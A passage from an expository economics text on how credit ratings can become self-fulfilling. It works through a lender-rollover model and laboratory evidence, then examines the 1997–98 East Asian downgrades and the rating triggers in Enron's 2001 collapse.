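The rater has an imperfect estimate of θ and gives a good rating if the estimate is at or above a cutoff. Suppose λ is 0.8, lenders' estimates may be wrong by up to 5 in either direction, and the rater's by up to 3. Without a rater, the country needs reserves of 0.80, and the lender who is just willing to stay has an estimate of 3.8. For that lender, reserves could be anywhere from −1.2 to 8.8, with an 80% chance that they are at least 0.80.

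Now suppose the rater uses a cutoff of 0.863. This lender learns nothing new from a good rating, which implies only that reserves are at least about −2.1. A bad rating implies that reserves are at most about 3.9. That rules out the best part of the range and lowers the chance that reserves are at least 0.80 to about 60%, so the lender leaves. Other lenders reason the same way, which gives each a further reason to leave, and the default point rises to 0.927. Only lenders with estimates of about 5.2 or more now stay.

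The difference arises because cash is scarce. Lenders who want their money back soon will renew the loan only if their own information is very favourable. A bad rating contradicts that information, while a good rating is mostly consistent with it.

The rater chooses its cutoff with this in mind. An outside observer with the same information, but whose opinion nobody heard, would predict default if its estimate were below 0.80. If the rater used the same cutoff and its estimate was exactly 0.80, a good call would have a 50% chance of being right. A bad call would have a 52.1% chance, because the call itself would raise the default point to 0.928. The rater would therefore do better to call the country bad at 0.80, which means raising its cutoff.

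The rater has no reason to raise the cutoff further once a good rating and a bad rating are equally likely to be right, which happens when the cutoff is halfway between the two default points. In this example, the default point is 0.80 after a good rating and (7.4 − 0.2τ)/7.8 after a bad one, where τ is the cutoff. Setting τ equal to their average gives 0.863. A rater whose estimate is exactly at this cutoff has a 51.1% chance of being right with either rating.

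The reverse is true when cash is plentiful. Lenders who are considering not renewing have pessimistic private estimates, so a good rating can change their minds, while a bad one mostly confirms what they already suspected.

| | Cash scarce (λ = 0.8) | Cash plentiful (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves needed without a rater | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Reserves needed after a good rating | 0.800 | 0.073 |
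| Reserves needed after a bad rating | 0.927 | 0.200 |
| Rater's cutoff for a good rating | 0.863 | 0.137 |

The presence of a rater raises the risk of default when that risk is already high and lowers it when the risk is low, an effect Holden and colleagues call procyclical. The rater also looks harsh in a crisis and generous in a boom, compared with the silent observer. This pattern arises here without incompetence or conflicts of interest, which critics often blame for it.

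In this example, the rater has a small effect on the average country. If reserves were equally likely to take any value between −6 and 7, the rater would raise the overall probability of default from 52.3% to 52.8%. But a country with reserves of 0.85, which would be safe without a rater, would have about a 50% chance of receiving a bad rating and defaulting as a result.

A regulator could not solve the problem by telling agencies to rate more leniently in a crisis, because lenders would trust good ratings less and take a bad one as a sign that the country was in serious trouble. In an earlier version of the work, *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (2014), Holden and colleagues found that a rater biased in favour of borrowers makes default more common.

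The harmful half of the result probably applies to more loans than the helpful half. λ is below one half only if the promised payment is worth more than twice what a lender gets by leaving, which could be true of lenders who would take a heavy loss by pulling out early. A lender whose loan has just matured can usually collect the full amount and gives up only ordinary interest by leaving, so its λ is close to 1. But a high λ limits the damage a bad rating can do. If the country already needs reserves of 0.95 to survive, a bad rating can raise that figure to 1 at most.

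The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that lenders change their beliefs only if a rating rules out something they had thought possible, whereas a fully rational lender would learn a little from any rating. Holden and colleagues expect the result to hold without this assumption, but they do not prove it.

### When the rater's word decides the outcome

The rater in the example has poor information, since its estimate can be wrong by three times the country's maturing debt. Holden and colleagues assume poor information so that the model has a single outcome. A rater with much worse information than the lenders would have no influence, which would happen in the example if its estimate could be wrong by 8 or more.

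At the opposite extreme, the rater knows θ exactly and gives a good rating whenever θ is at least 0.5. A good rating proves to every lender that reserves are above zero. The pessimistic chain of reasoning cannot start, because it begins with lenders who think default may be certain. The optimistic chain continues all the way down, so everyone stays and the country survives. A bad rating proves that reserves are below 1, so the optimistic chain cannot start, and everyone leaves.

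The rater's predictions are therefore always correct, and they would also be correct with a cutoff of 0.1 or 0.9. A country with reserves of 0.5 survives if the cutoff is 0.1 and defaults if it is 0.9. As in the loan example, the rater has no reason based on accuracy to prefer either cutoff.

The draft's Proposition 1, that bad ratings have more influence when cash is scarce, can also fail here. When λ is 0.9, a bad rating from this agency raises the reserves the country needs from 0.9 to 1, while a good rating lowers them to 0. A well-informed agency that set a low cutoff could therefore do far more good than harm in a crisis. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits also argue that ratings can help lenders coordinate on the better outcome.

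### Lenders who can choose how much to learn

Bannier and Tyrell (2005), in *Modelling the role of credit rating agencies*, reach a more favourable conclusion than Carlson and Hale with a similar model. The result reverses because they let lenders improve the precision of their private information when the agency arrives, whereas Carlson and Hale hold it fixed. If a rating makes several outcomes possible and the market seems likely to settle on the bad one, lenders have a reason to do more research. Once their private information is precise enough, only one outcome is possible again. A more precise rating widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which gives lenders a stronger incentive to do their own research.

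Bannier and Tyrell also give the agency aims besides accuracy. It wants to stay close to its competitors' ratings and to avoid pushing a client into default, which would lose it future fees. Such an agency puts less of its own information into the rating. This too makes a single outcome more likely, but it makes the rating less informative.

The argument about research seems incomplete, because Bannier and Tyrell do not model what research costs. Each lender in their model is also too small to affect the number of possible outcomes, so it would pay for its own research while everyone shared the benefit. Lenders might still do research to improve their own decisions, but the danger of a bad collective outcome does not by itself give any one of them enough reason to do it. Bannier and Tyrell accept that a rating can still increase the number of possible outcomes if private information is not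 precise enough.

### Inflated ratings and gambling firms

Unlike the passive borrowers discussed so far, the firm in Goldstein and Huang's model chooses among a safer investment, a gamble with a high possible payoff but a low expected return, and immediate default. The agency earns more from a high rating but suffers a very large loss if a highly rated firm defaults immediately. It therefore gives the high rating to every firm above a certain level of financial strength, including some that will gamble.

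Lenders know that ratings can be inflated, but they can still infer from an inflated rating that the firm is not hopeless. They are therefore more willing to lend, and the firm's borrowing costs fall. With cheaper finance, a fairly strong firm has more to lose, so it switches from the gamble to the safer investment. But a weak firm that should have closed can now afford to gamble on recovery. Goldstein and Huang show that the overall effect on economic efficiency may be good or bad, and is more likely to be bad if the gamble offers a large payoff when it succeeds. The harm depends on the firm being able to choose its investment. In a version of the model where credit quality is fixed, the information in ratings always improves efficiency.

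*Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) tested a simplified version of this model in a laboratory. In Barcelona, 230 students played 15 rounds in groups of five. In each round, every student had 100 points and chose whether to keep them or invest them in a firm. The firm's own funds were equally likely to be anywhere between −400 and 200 points, and a computer decided what the firm did based on those funds plus the students' investments.

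| Firm's total funds | Firm's action | Payment to each investor |
|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Safer project | 200 points with 90% probability |
| 0 to 299 | Gamble | 200 points with 20% probability |
| Below 0 | Default | Nothing |

Each student received a private estimate of the firm's own funds, accurate to within 30 points. Half the students also saw a public rating, which was A if these funds were at least −31 and B if they were lower. The instructions described an A as a forecast that the firm would choose the safer project. They did not mention that the rating might be inflated, although in theory some A-rated firms would gamble.

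Among firms strong enough for an A, an average of 4.33 students out of five invested when they could see the rating, compared with 4.03 when there was no rating. Among firms in the B range, the average was 0.40 with a rating and 0.83 without. The evidence for the effect of a B is stronger, because the difference for the stronger firms was not statistically significant when Bayona and colleagues compared whole sessions, and there were only 12 sessions. Firms chose the safer project in 43% of cases with ratings and 36% without, and they gambled in 16% of cases with ratings and 21% without.

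The 2023 draft reported no significant increase in gambling among A-rated firms. In a later version, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025) conclude that inflated ratings let some weak firms gamble, but that the benefits were larger. An online appendix (2026) reports that the results for individual students hold after allowing for their attitudes to risk and loss.

The experiment also shows why students followed the ratings. Before each decision, they stated what they thought the firm's own funds were and how many others would invest. One more investor adds as much to the firm's total as another 100 points of its own funds. Yet in the sessions with ratings, the decision to invest was over twice as strongly linked to expecting one more investor as to believing that the firm had another 100 points. Students received no payment for accurate beliefs, and some may have assumed that others would make the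 same choice they had already made. Even so, this is fairly direct evidence that people use a rating to predict each other's behaviour, as the rollover game assumes.

Bayona and colleagues count it as a benefit that B ratings stopped students from funding gambles. But many B-rated firms would have chosen the safer project if enough students had invested. If four students had invested in a firm with own funds of −100, for example, each would have had a 90% chance of doubling their money. The same was possible, with enough investors, for any firm with own funds of at least −200, so about 28% of all firms received a forecast of default that students could have proved wrong by investing together. Without ratings, students rarely managed this either, since on average fewer than one in five invested in firms in the B range.

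## East Asia, 1997–98: late and steep downgrades

In mid-1997, South Korea's banks and companies owed foreign banks about $70 billion due within a year, and the country had about $34 billion in reserves. It could pay if the foreign banks renewed about half of these loans, which would put it in the range of the rollover game where either outcome is possible. By Christmas it had almost run out of dollars, and all three big agencies had cut its government's rating to junk. Critics accused the agencies of missing the crisis and then making it worse.

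### How far and how fast the ratings fell

The crisis began on 2 July 1997, when Thailand gave up defending its currency. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, list the rating changes. Moody's had lowered Thailand from A2 to A3 in April, but S&P did not act until 3 September. By December Moody's rated Thailand Ba1, five notches below A2, while S&P stopped in January at BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Moody's cut Indonesia from Baa3 to Ba1 in December and to B3 by March 1998. By May S&P rated it CCC+, eight notches below its pre-crisis BBB. The agencies had anticipated little of this. A table in Reinhart (2002), *Default, currency crises, and sovereign credit ratings*, shows that S&P's outlook for neighbouring Malaysia was positive eight days before Thailand's currency fell.

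Korea fell from the greatest height. The table gives its rating at the end of each month in 1997.

| Agency | September | October | November | December | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | A1 | A1 | A3 | Ba1 | 6 notches |
| S&P | AA- | A+ | A- | B+ | 10 notches |
| Fitch | AA- | AA- | A | B- | 12 notches |

Reisen (2002) notes in *Ratings since the Asian Crisis* that no government's rating had ever changed by so much, and that changes that large were rare even among American companies.

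The run on Korea was well advanced before the steepest downgrades. The central bank's usable reserves fell from about $22 billion at the end of October to about $7 billion at the end of November, when all three agencies still rated the country at least A- or its equivalent. The government asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help on 21 November, and on 4 December the IMF approved a loan of $21 billion as part of a package of about $58 billion, but foreign banks kept withdrawing funds. On 12 December Moody's still rated Korea Baa2, two notches above junk. The downgrades to junk came shortly before Christmas, and on 23 December the won fell to nearly 2,000 to the dollar, from about 900 in the summer.

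So the loss of investment grade cannot explain why Korea lost most of its reserves. It could still have made the run harder to stop once the IMF's money began to arrive.

### Why investment grade mattered

Downgrades of the Korean government mattered because of the sovereign ceiling, which lowered the ratings of Korean banks and companies along with the government's own. The government had no dollar bonds outstanding before the crisis, so it had none whose yield a downgrade could raise. Across the region, as Reisen describes, junk status led to forced sales and let some foreign creditors call in their loans. Local banks could also no longer issue international letters of credit, which guarantee payment to a foreign seller. Without one, an importer may have to pay in advance in dollars, which are scarce in a crisis.

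Prices also reacted more strongly around the investment-grade boundary. Ferri and colleagues cite figures from Moody's for October 1994, when the nine notches from Aaa to Baa3 added about one percentage point to yields, and the next two notches added another. They also used the bonds of 15 emerging economies to estimate how much each notch contributed to the difference in spreads between Aaa and B3. The step from Baa3 to Ba1 accounted for 6% of that difference in early 1997 and 16% in the last two months of the year. The estimates are rough because there were so few bonds, and they even imply that investors in the crisis regarded Ba3 as slightly safer than Ba2.

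### The charge of overcorrection

To test whether the downgrades were excessive, Ferri and colleagues modeled how agencies normally rate governments. They gave Aaa a value of 100 and subtracted 5 points for each notch below it. Using data on 17 countries from 1989 to 1998, they related each country's lowest Moody's rating of the year to income, growth, inflation, the budget, the current account, foreign debt and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In a second version, they replaced total foreign debt with the ratio of short-term debt (plus the current account balance) to reserves, because the agencies had said after the crisis that they should have paid more attention to it.

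Ferri and colleagues treated each actual rating as a weighted average of the model's prediction and the agency's own judgement, so they attributed any gap between the actual and predicted ratings to judgement. Before the crisis, Korea's rating was about two notches higher than predicted and Thailand's was one to two notches higher. At the end of 1997 both countries were rated Ba1, which is junk, although neither version of the model ever predicted a junk rating for either country. They concluded that the agencies had been too generous in the boom and too harsh in the crisis. They suggested that the agencies had damaged their reputations by missing the crisis and became severe to repair them.

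Using Moody's ratings probably understates their case, because Moody's was the mildest of the three agencies on Korea. S&P's B+ was three notches below Moody's Ba1, and Fitch's B- was five below.

But the model is a weak standard for judging what rating Korea deserved. It explains only 30% to 33% of the variation in ratings, so a gap of a few notches may reflect something it leaves out. It also compares the lowest rating of the year with economic figures for the whole year, which can easily miss a run that lasts a few weeks, and Korea's economy was still growing for most of 1997. Each increase of 1 in the ratio of short-term debt to reserves lowers the predicted rating by 2 points. With short-term debt of $70 billion, a fall in reserves from $34 billion to $7 billion raises the ratio from about 2 to 10, which lowers the prediction by 16 points, or about three notches.

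In 1998 the predicted ratings fell towards the actual ones. Ferri and colleagues saw this as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the downgrades drove away capital and damaged the economies until they matched their ratings. But the predicted ratings would also have fallen towards the actual ones if the agencies had foreseen the recession. Korea's economy shrank by more than 5% in 1998, and a good forecaster would have lowered the rating before the annual figures showed the contraction. Furman and Stiglitz (1998), in *Economic Crises*, report that countries hit by both a currency and a banking crisis often lost 5% to 12% of output in the first year, so a forecaster had reason to expect a severe recession whatever the agencies did.

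The reputation argument is plausible, but Ferri and colleagues did not test it. They mention that agencies may instead prefer to err on the low side because investors notice large losses more than missed gains. In Holden and colleagues' model, even a rater that wants only to be right looks harsh in a crisis.

### Mora's reply

Mora (2006), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings: Guilty Beyond Reasonable Doubt?*, repeated the comparison using an ordered probit, which estimates from the ratings themselves where one grade ends and the next begins. Ferri and colleagues had either treated all notches as equal or used bond spreads to weight them. Mora also considered influences outside the usual economic statistics, including a country's default history and the recent spread on its bonds.

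Mora's results agree with the earlier ones about the boom but not about the crisis. Ratings were higher than predicted before the crisis, but the downgrades during it were not excessive, according to the summary in Costa's *Euro Crisis* (2013). Mora also found that ratings rose less than predicted once the economies recovered. This evidence suggests that ratings are sticky, meaning that they respond slowly to both good and bad news, partly because the agencies intend them to. Korea's fall from AA- to B+ would then include an overdue correction as well as a response to the events of those two months.

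Other evidence suggests that the agencies changed their methods during the crisis. Reisen reports a study by Jüttner and McCarthy in which interest rate gaps with the United States and the real exchange rate helped to explain emerging-market ratings in mid-1998 but not in mid-1997. A country that looked vulnerable on these measures could therefore lose several notches partly because the agencies had begun to consider them.

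Mora's reply seems stronger than the original charge, because it explains both the high ratings before the crisis and the low ones after it. But Mora addresses a narrower question than whether the downgrades did harm. If an early downgrade raises a country's spread, and the model uses that spread to predict the next rating, a further downgrade will look justified even though the first one helped cause it.

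### What timing can show about cause

If rating agencies set off crises, downgrades should come before them. Reinhart tested this with ratings from Moody's, S&P and the magazine *Institutional Investor* for 46 to 62 economies between 1979 and 1999. Changes in Moody's and S&P ratings did not help predict currency crises, and ratings fell afterwards. In the year after a currency crisis, the magazine's score for emerging economies dropped by 10.8% on average, about five times as much as for developed ones.

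This was a reasonable response, because currency crises in poorer countries often precede default. In a separate sample of 58 economies with 151 currency crises and 113 defaults, Reinhart found that an emerging economy had a 46% chance of defaulting within two years of a currency crisis. Much of its debt is in dollars, so the debt becomes harder to repay when its currency falls. Ratings predicted defaults better than they predicted currency crises, but they were less reliable when Reinhart also counted countries that she thought would almost certainly have defaulted without a bailout, including Korea and Thailand.

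Late ratings can still move markets. In *Emerging Market Risk and Sovereign Credit Ratings*, Larraín, Reisen and von Maltzan (1997) found a highly significant reaction when agencies put an emerging economy's bonds on review for a possible downgrade. According to Reinhart, they also found that ratings helped predict later spreads, and vice versa. In *Sovereign credit ratings, emerging market risk and financial market volatility*, Reisen and von Maltzan (1998) warned against overestimating the independent long-run effect of ratings, since agencies and investors seemed to judge countries in much the same way. Ferri and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Reisen and von Maltzan in which rating changes helped predict spreads during the Asian crisis. Such predictive tests show which series moves first, but they can't establish causation.

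Kaminsky and Schmukler (2002), in *Emerging Market Instability*, measured the daily effects of 244 changes in ratings and outlooks for 16 emerging economies between January 1990 and June 2000. A downgrade or a worse outlook raised the country's own bond spread by about 2% on the day, for example from 5 percentage points to 5.1. During crises the rise was 2.8%, and a downgrade elsewhere in the region had an equally large effect. Outside crises, changes in other countries' ratings had no clear effect.

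Kaminsky and Schmukler also looked at the ten days on either side of a change. Spreads rose by up to 7% before a downgrade and then stayed roughly level. This could mean that agencies follow the market, or that investors see downgrades coming. Suppose a cut to junk would force sales and add 2 percentage points to a spread. If investors learn on Monday that there is a 70% chance of a cut on Friday, the spread rises by about 1.4 points on Monday and by only 0.6 when the agency acts. Someone who measured only Friday's change would miss most of the effect and might conclude that the agency was copying the market. Kaminsky and Schmukler think that agencies follow the market, but they base this partly on anecdotes.

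Their study also provides little evidence on the worst weeks in Asia. It has no 1997 bond spreads from Korea, Thailand, Indonesia or Malaysia. For the ten-day comparison, Kaminsky and Schmukler excluded rating changes that came close together, to isolate each change's effect. That left a single Korean downgrade. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of an ordinary downgrade, but it removes the rapid series of cuts one would expect in a spiral.

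*The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises* defends the agencies by pointing out that most of the Asian downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended, and some came afterward, which makes it hard to argue that they accelerated it. In Korea, however, the crisis ended soon after the downgrades because governments intervened, and the alarm that followed the downgrades may have been one of their reasons.

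### The January 1998 rollover

The IMF's loan of 4 December had not stopped the run, because the banks that asked for repayment first would get the new dollars. On 24 December the IMF and a group of rich countries agreed to provide $10 billion earlier than planned. Those countries' central banks and finance ministries also pressed commercial banks to renew their loans to Korea temporarily. At the end of January the banks agreed to exchange about $24 billion of short-term loans for new ones lasting one to three years. The Korean government guaranteed the new loans, which paid interest 2.25 to 2.75 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other.

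The agreement is good evidence that coordination was a large part of the problem. Banks that had been leaving one by one stayed once they could all commit to staying, and Korea then rebuilt its reserves and kept paying its debts. If Korea had been unable to pay on any terms, the longer loans would only have postponed a default.

The effect of the agreement is hard to isolate, because the banks also received a higher interest rate, a government guarantee and the reassurance of more official money. These terms might have persuaded some banks to stay even without an agreement. But the government had almost no dollars left, so its dollar guarantee was worth little unless the other banks stayed too.

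The banks made the agreement while all three agencies rated Korea as junk, so the downgrades had not made default unavoidable. They may have worsened the run in late December, but there is no good evidence that Korea would have kept its lenders without them. S&P raised Korea's rating by three notches to BB+ in 1998, after the agreement, although the economy was in a deep recession.

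## Enron, 2001: a downgrade the agencies expected to be fatal

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, four days after all three agencies had cut it to junk. Korea had kept paying its debts after similar downgrades. Enron was the largest company to have gone bankrupt in the United States up to then. It had signed contracts under which junk status would make billions of dollars of debt payable early, and the agencies knew about most of that debt. But Enron's accounts were also fraudulent, so it might have failed whatever the agencies did.

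### What Enron owed if its rating fell

Much of Enron's profit came from trading energy. Its trading partners relied on it to honour contracts months or years ahead, so a weak rating could lead them to demand collateral or stop dealing with it. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by staff of the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, concluded that both the trading business and Enron's access to lenders depended on an investment-grade rating.

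Three of Enron's obligations also had rating triggers.

| Obligation | Amount | What made it payable early |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey trust | $2.4 billion | A share price below a set level, and a junk rating from any of the three agencies |
| Marlin trust | $915 million | The same two conditions |
| Note to an affiliated partnership | $690 million | A rating of BBB- from S&P |

The trusts belonged to a network of entities that kept debt off Enron's balance sheet. Their triggers had two conditions so that a general fall in the stock market could not set them off. But Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing published as *Rating the Raters* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2002) that Enron's share price had dropped below the Osprey level in May 2001. After that, a single agency could make the $2.4 billion payable by cutting Enron to junk. The trusts' assets could cover part of their debts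 but were losing value.

A rating trigger protects a lender if no other lender has one, because that lender can withdraw its money before the borrower's condition worsens. If many lenders have triggers, they all demand repayment at once. This resembles a run in the rollover game, except that nobody has to lose confidence, because the withdrawals are already written into the contracts.

### October 2001: bad news and the first downgrades

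Enron's chief executive resigned in August. Moody's asked whether any large losses were coming, and Enron said there were none. On 16 October the company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, and Moody's put Enron's rating on review for a downgrade. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Enron had used partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to hide losses and debt. Enron revealed an SEC inquiry on 22 October, and Fastow left two days later. By then the company was having trouble selling short-term debt, and it drew down its bank credit lines.

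On 25 October, S&P changed its outlook on Enron to negative and Fitch put the company on watch for a downgrade. The ratings themselves then changed as follows.

| Date (2001) | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 29 October | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 29 October | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 1 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ |
| 5 November | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- |
| 9 November | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- |
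| 28 November | B2 | B- | CC |

Enron's new managers visited S&P with a rescue plan that its analysts found insufficient, and S&P first downgraded Enron the next day. Yet on 2 November the same analysts told investors they were confident that there were no more surprises to come. They based this on a conversation with Enron's managers, who had also said they did not know what else was out there.

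### The downgrade that Moody's withheld

In early November Enron told the agencies that Dynegy, a financially stronger competitor, had agreed to buy it. The oil company ChevronTexaco, which owned 26% of Dynegy, would supply $1.5 billion of new equity. J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup would lend another $1 billion against collateral.

Moody's found in the terms that Dynegy and the banks could both withdraw if Enron's rating fell to junk, so the rating and the merger depended on each other. John Diaz, a Moody's managing director, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in a written statement that Moody's decided to cut Enron to Ba2, the second-highest junk grade, knowing what the cut would do to the company (*Testimony of John Diaz*, 2002).

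When Moody's called Enron on 8 November about the decision, Enron replied that the merger terms were about to improve, and Moody's held back its announcement. That day a senior Citigroup executive, Michael Carpenter, called the chief executive of Moody's, who said he did not get involved in ratings and referred Carpenter to a colleague. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury Secretary who was also at Citigroup, was to join the call but dropped off before it began. The head of J.P. Morgan Chase met Moody's staff, and the head of the New York Stock Exchange left a message. No government official called, and S&P and Fitch reported no such calls.

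The banks agreed to invest $500 million in equity. The parties also took the rating triggers out of the merger and loan agreements and removed some of the other terms that would have let Dynegy withdraw. On 9 November Moody's cut Enron only to Baa3, the lowest investment grade. Diaz said that the decision changed because of the new terms, not the calls. This is plausible, because the new terms made the merger more likely, but the bankers who called stood to lose money or fees if Enron failed.

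Boot and Milbourn's *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (2002) argues that an agency reviewing a rating makes an implicit bargain with the borrower, which promises to repair its finances in return for keeping its rating. Moody's obtained real concessions in much this way, by threatening to downgrade Enron. In the paper's model, a good firm may choose either a safe project or a gamble, depending on what investors expect, and a rating can fix expectations on the safe project if enough investors follow it. But the model also includes bad firms, which can only gamble, and a favourable rating does not reform them. On 8 November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by about $500 million, roughly a fifth of the total, over four and a half years.

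### Was investment grade accurate in November?

All three agencies said they kept Enron at investment grade after 9 November only because of the merger. Diaz told the Senate committee that Moody's had relied on three judgements: that the new money would keep Enron alive until the merger, that the merger would go through, and that the combined company would be investment grade. Senator Robert Bennett objected that Enron would fail if any one of these was wrong. Even if each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 73%, assuming they were independent.

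Ronald Barone, the manager responsible for S&P's Enron rating, told the committee that S&P had thought the odds of the Dynegy merger were much better than even, and that it would have cut the rating if they had been 50/50 (*Testimony of Ronald M. Barone*, 2002). This was the wrong test. If Enron was likely to go bankrupt without Dynegy, an investment-grade rating was accurate only if the merger was almost certain. According to the same testimony, only 6.64% of issuers first rated BBB had defaulted in the previous fifteen years, so even an 80% chance of the merger succeeding would have left Enron far riskier than a typical BBB company.

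A moderately lower rating would not have been accurate either. Suppose the merger had a 70% chance of success as long as Enron stayed at investment grade, and that Enron would default without it. A 30% risk of default is between Barone's figures for BB (19.52%) and B (35.76%). But publishing either grade would have made the trusts' $3.3 billion payable and raised the risk to nearly 100%. Under these assumptions, only a rating that indicated imminent default would still have been accurate after publication.

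The agencies partly avoided this problem by warning investors in words. S&P said on 9 November that Enron would probably fall below investment grade without the merger. Fitch said the same day that it would expect to cut Enron to a highly speculative grade if the merger failed, and on 21 November it called Enron's condition without a merger "untenable". Moody's also cut Enron's short-term rating to speculative grade. The triggers in the trusts depended only on long-term letter grades, so these warnings could not set them off.

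Jonathan Macey, a law professor, complained at the hearing that investors had needed to know what would happen if the merger failed. The agencies had explained this in their press releases, but those warnings were much less useful to investors who looked only at the letter grade, such as funds whose rules referred only to the grade.

### The last three weeks

S&P's cut to BBB- on 9 November made the $690 million note payable by 27 November. The agencies learned of the note only when Enron published its quarterly report on 19 November. Enron's managers told S&P that they had not known about it either. S&P reaffirmed its rating the next day. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, none of the agencies asked whether there were other triggers.

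Enron was still using up cash quickly. On 25 November it told Moody's that Dynegy and the banks would add another $500 million of equity, and that the banks were looking to provide $1 billion in credit lines. The draft terms that arrived the next day offered far less equity than promised and contained a new rating trigger. The banks also refused to provide the credit lines. Moody's decided on 27 November to cut Enron to B2, and all three agencies announced their downgrades on the 28th, before Dynegy publicly abandoned the merger. S&P warned that bankruptcy was "a distinct possibility" if the merger fell through.

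The downgrades of late October and early November mostly reflected earlier bad news. Enron had drawn down its credit lines before the first one, and newspapers had already published the main allegations.

S&P's downgrade on 9 November clearly worsened Enron's position. It made $690 million payable, nearly half of the $1.5 billion Enron was to receive through Dynegy. The contract tied payment to a rating of BBB-, so this effect can be attributed to the downgrade itself rather than to the news behind it.

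It is harder to say whether the final downgrades determined the outcome. Macey told the committee that the price of Enron's bonds had fallen from $85 to $35 in the two weeks before they lost investment grade. Banks had refused more credit, and trading partners were demanding more assurance. This suggests that Enron was already close to failure. But bondholders may have sold partly because they expected the downgrade, so the fall in price does not show that Enron would have failed with a stable rating. The downgrades then meant that Enron also had to find the trusts' $3.3 billion, which was more than all the equity and loans in the merger agreement of 9 November. The downgrades probably brought the bankruptcy forward and removed a small remaining chance of avoiding it.

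### Could an honestly rated Enron have survived?

The agencies' witnesses agreed they would have acted sooner had they known the truth. They said S&P would have withdrawn its rating, Moody's would have rated Enron lower, probably for a few years, and Fitch would have lowered its rating well before 2001. Barone cited a newspaper report that Enron had disguised $3.9 billion of loans as financial hedges since 1992.

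A lower rating in 1999 might have been accurate and survivable. Diaz said that companies rated Ba can carry on for many years, and estimated from memory that about 80% survive for ten. Investors who knew the truth would probably have refused to finance so many partnerships, so Enron would have been smaller, with fewer triggers. But it might have collapsed earlier, because its trading partners cared so much about its credit.

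By November 2001, Enron could survive only if a buyer took on debts that it did not fully know about. Diaz doubted that Dynegy or the banks knew how bad the situation was. A rating agency that did know would have had to allow for the chance that Dynegy would find out and leave. Enron therefore probably could not have survived any accurate rating at that point. The borrower in the loan example, by contrast, could repay comfortably if lenders expected repayment.

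The delay cost investors who relied on the rating. Someone who bought a bond at $85 because Enron was still investment grade, and held it until the price fell to $35, lost 59%. But whoever sold the bond avoided that loss, so the delay mainly shifted losses from one investor to another. Funds that had to sell once Enron was junk would have received more on 8 November than on 28 November, although a downgrade on the earlier date would itself have lowered the price.

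The harm extended to shareholders as well as bondholders. A stock analyst had told an earlier hearing that the agencies' confidence supported a recommendation to buy Enron shares. The shares fell from $8.41 on 8 November to just over $1 on the day of the final downgrades.

### The agencies' defence and the committee's criticism

Barone told the committee that Enron was a fraud problem, not a ratings problem. S&P relied on audited accounts and could not compel Enron to hand over documents. In 1999 and 2000 Enron gave the agencies what it called a "kitchen sink" presentation, supposedly a complete list of its obligations, which left out several of the partnerships. S&P had also added $2 billion to $4 billion of debt-like obligations to Enron's reported figures, and had repeatedly refused its requests for an A rating. Leo O'Neill, the president of S&P, made a similar defence in *Credit Watch*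 (2003), an article in CFO magazine, saying that the system was "not geared to uncover fraud".

The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs replied that the agencies had not used the powers they had. S&P's analysts did not read the statements Enron sent to shareholders before its annual meetings, although the 2001 statement named one of the hidden partnerships and identified Fastow as its general partner. Enron refused to say how much of its profit came from trading, which the chief credit officer of Moody's called fundamental information. The agencies could have threatened to withdraw their ratings but did not. The staff recommended that the SEC set standards for how agencies derive ratings and train analysts, and check that the agencies met them.

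Enron's fraud is a reasonable defence, at least in part, of the ratings before October 2001, because even careful analysts might have missed the disguised loans, but it is a weak one for the ratings in November. By then the agencies knew that Enron had misstated its profits, that its managers did not know what else was hidden, and that it could not survive alone.

More diligence would not have removed the triggers, though. If the agencies had discovered the fraud in the summer of 2001, they would have faced the same choice between a rating that was too high and one that triggered repayment of the debts.

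### Changes in policy on rating triggers

In December 2001 S&P wrote that "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". By this reasoning, a rating trigger does harm only after a downgrade, so an agency that expects to leave the rating unchanged can ignore the trigger.

But companies are also downgraded for ordinary business reasons. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of falling to junk, and one in five companies default after such a fall. Its risk of default by this route is 2%. If a trigger raises the default rate after a fall to four in five, the risk is 8%. The company carries the extra 6 percentage points of risk before any downgrade, so an accurate rating should include them.

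S&P's argument is strongest for a company rated just above the trigger, where even a one-notch cut would set it off. If a company is rated several notches higher, an agency can lower the rating to reflect the trigger without setting it off. S&P revised its position in 2004.

Moody's published a report on triggers in December 2001. Diaz said it described how triggers could have highly disruptive consequences for lenders as well as borrowers. Moody's called for more disclosure because its 2002 survey found triggers at most firms, and it introduced the stress tests for triggers that Manso analyses. Enron would almost certainly have failed such a test in November 2001. But an agency can test only the triggers it knows about, as the $690 million note suggests.

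Macey suggested basing triggers on spreads instead of ratings. A trigger might take effect if a company's spread over government bonds rose from 2 percentage points to 9. Steven Schwarcz, another law professor at the hearing, answered that this works only for heavily traded bonds, and that an International Monetary Fund study had found ratings more reliable than spreads. Under Macey's proposal, agencies would no longer be responsible for calling in a company's debts, but the feedback would continue. Investors who feared the trigger would sell the company's bonds, which would push the spread towards the trigger level.

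### Do agencies hesitate to issue a fatal downgrade?

Macey compared Enron's position to a game of chicken, in which a company with rating triggers dares the agencies to cause its collapse. The events of November 2001 only partly support this comparison. Moody's decided on a downgrade that it knew might be fatal to Enron, but then accepted a reason to delay it.

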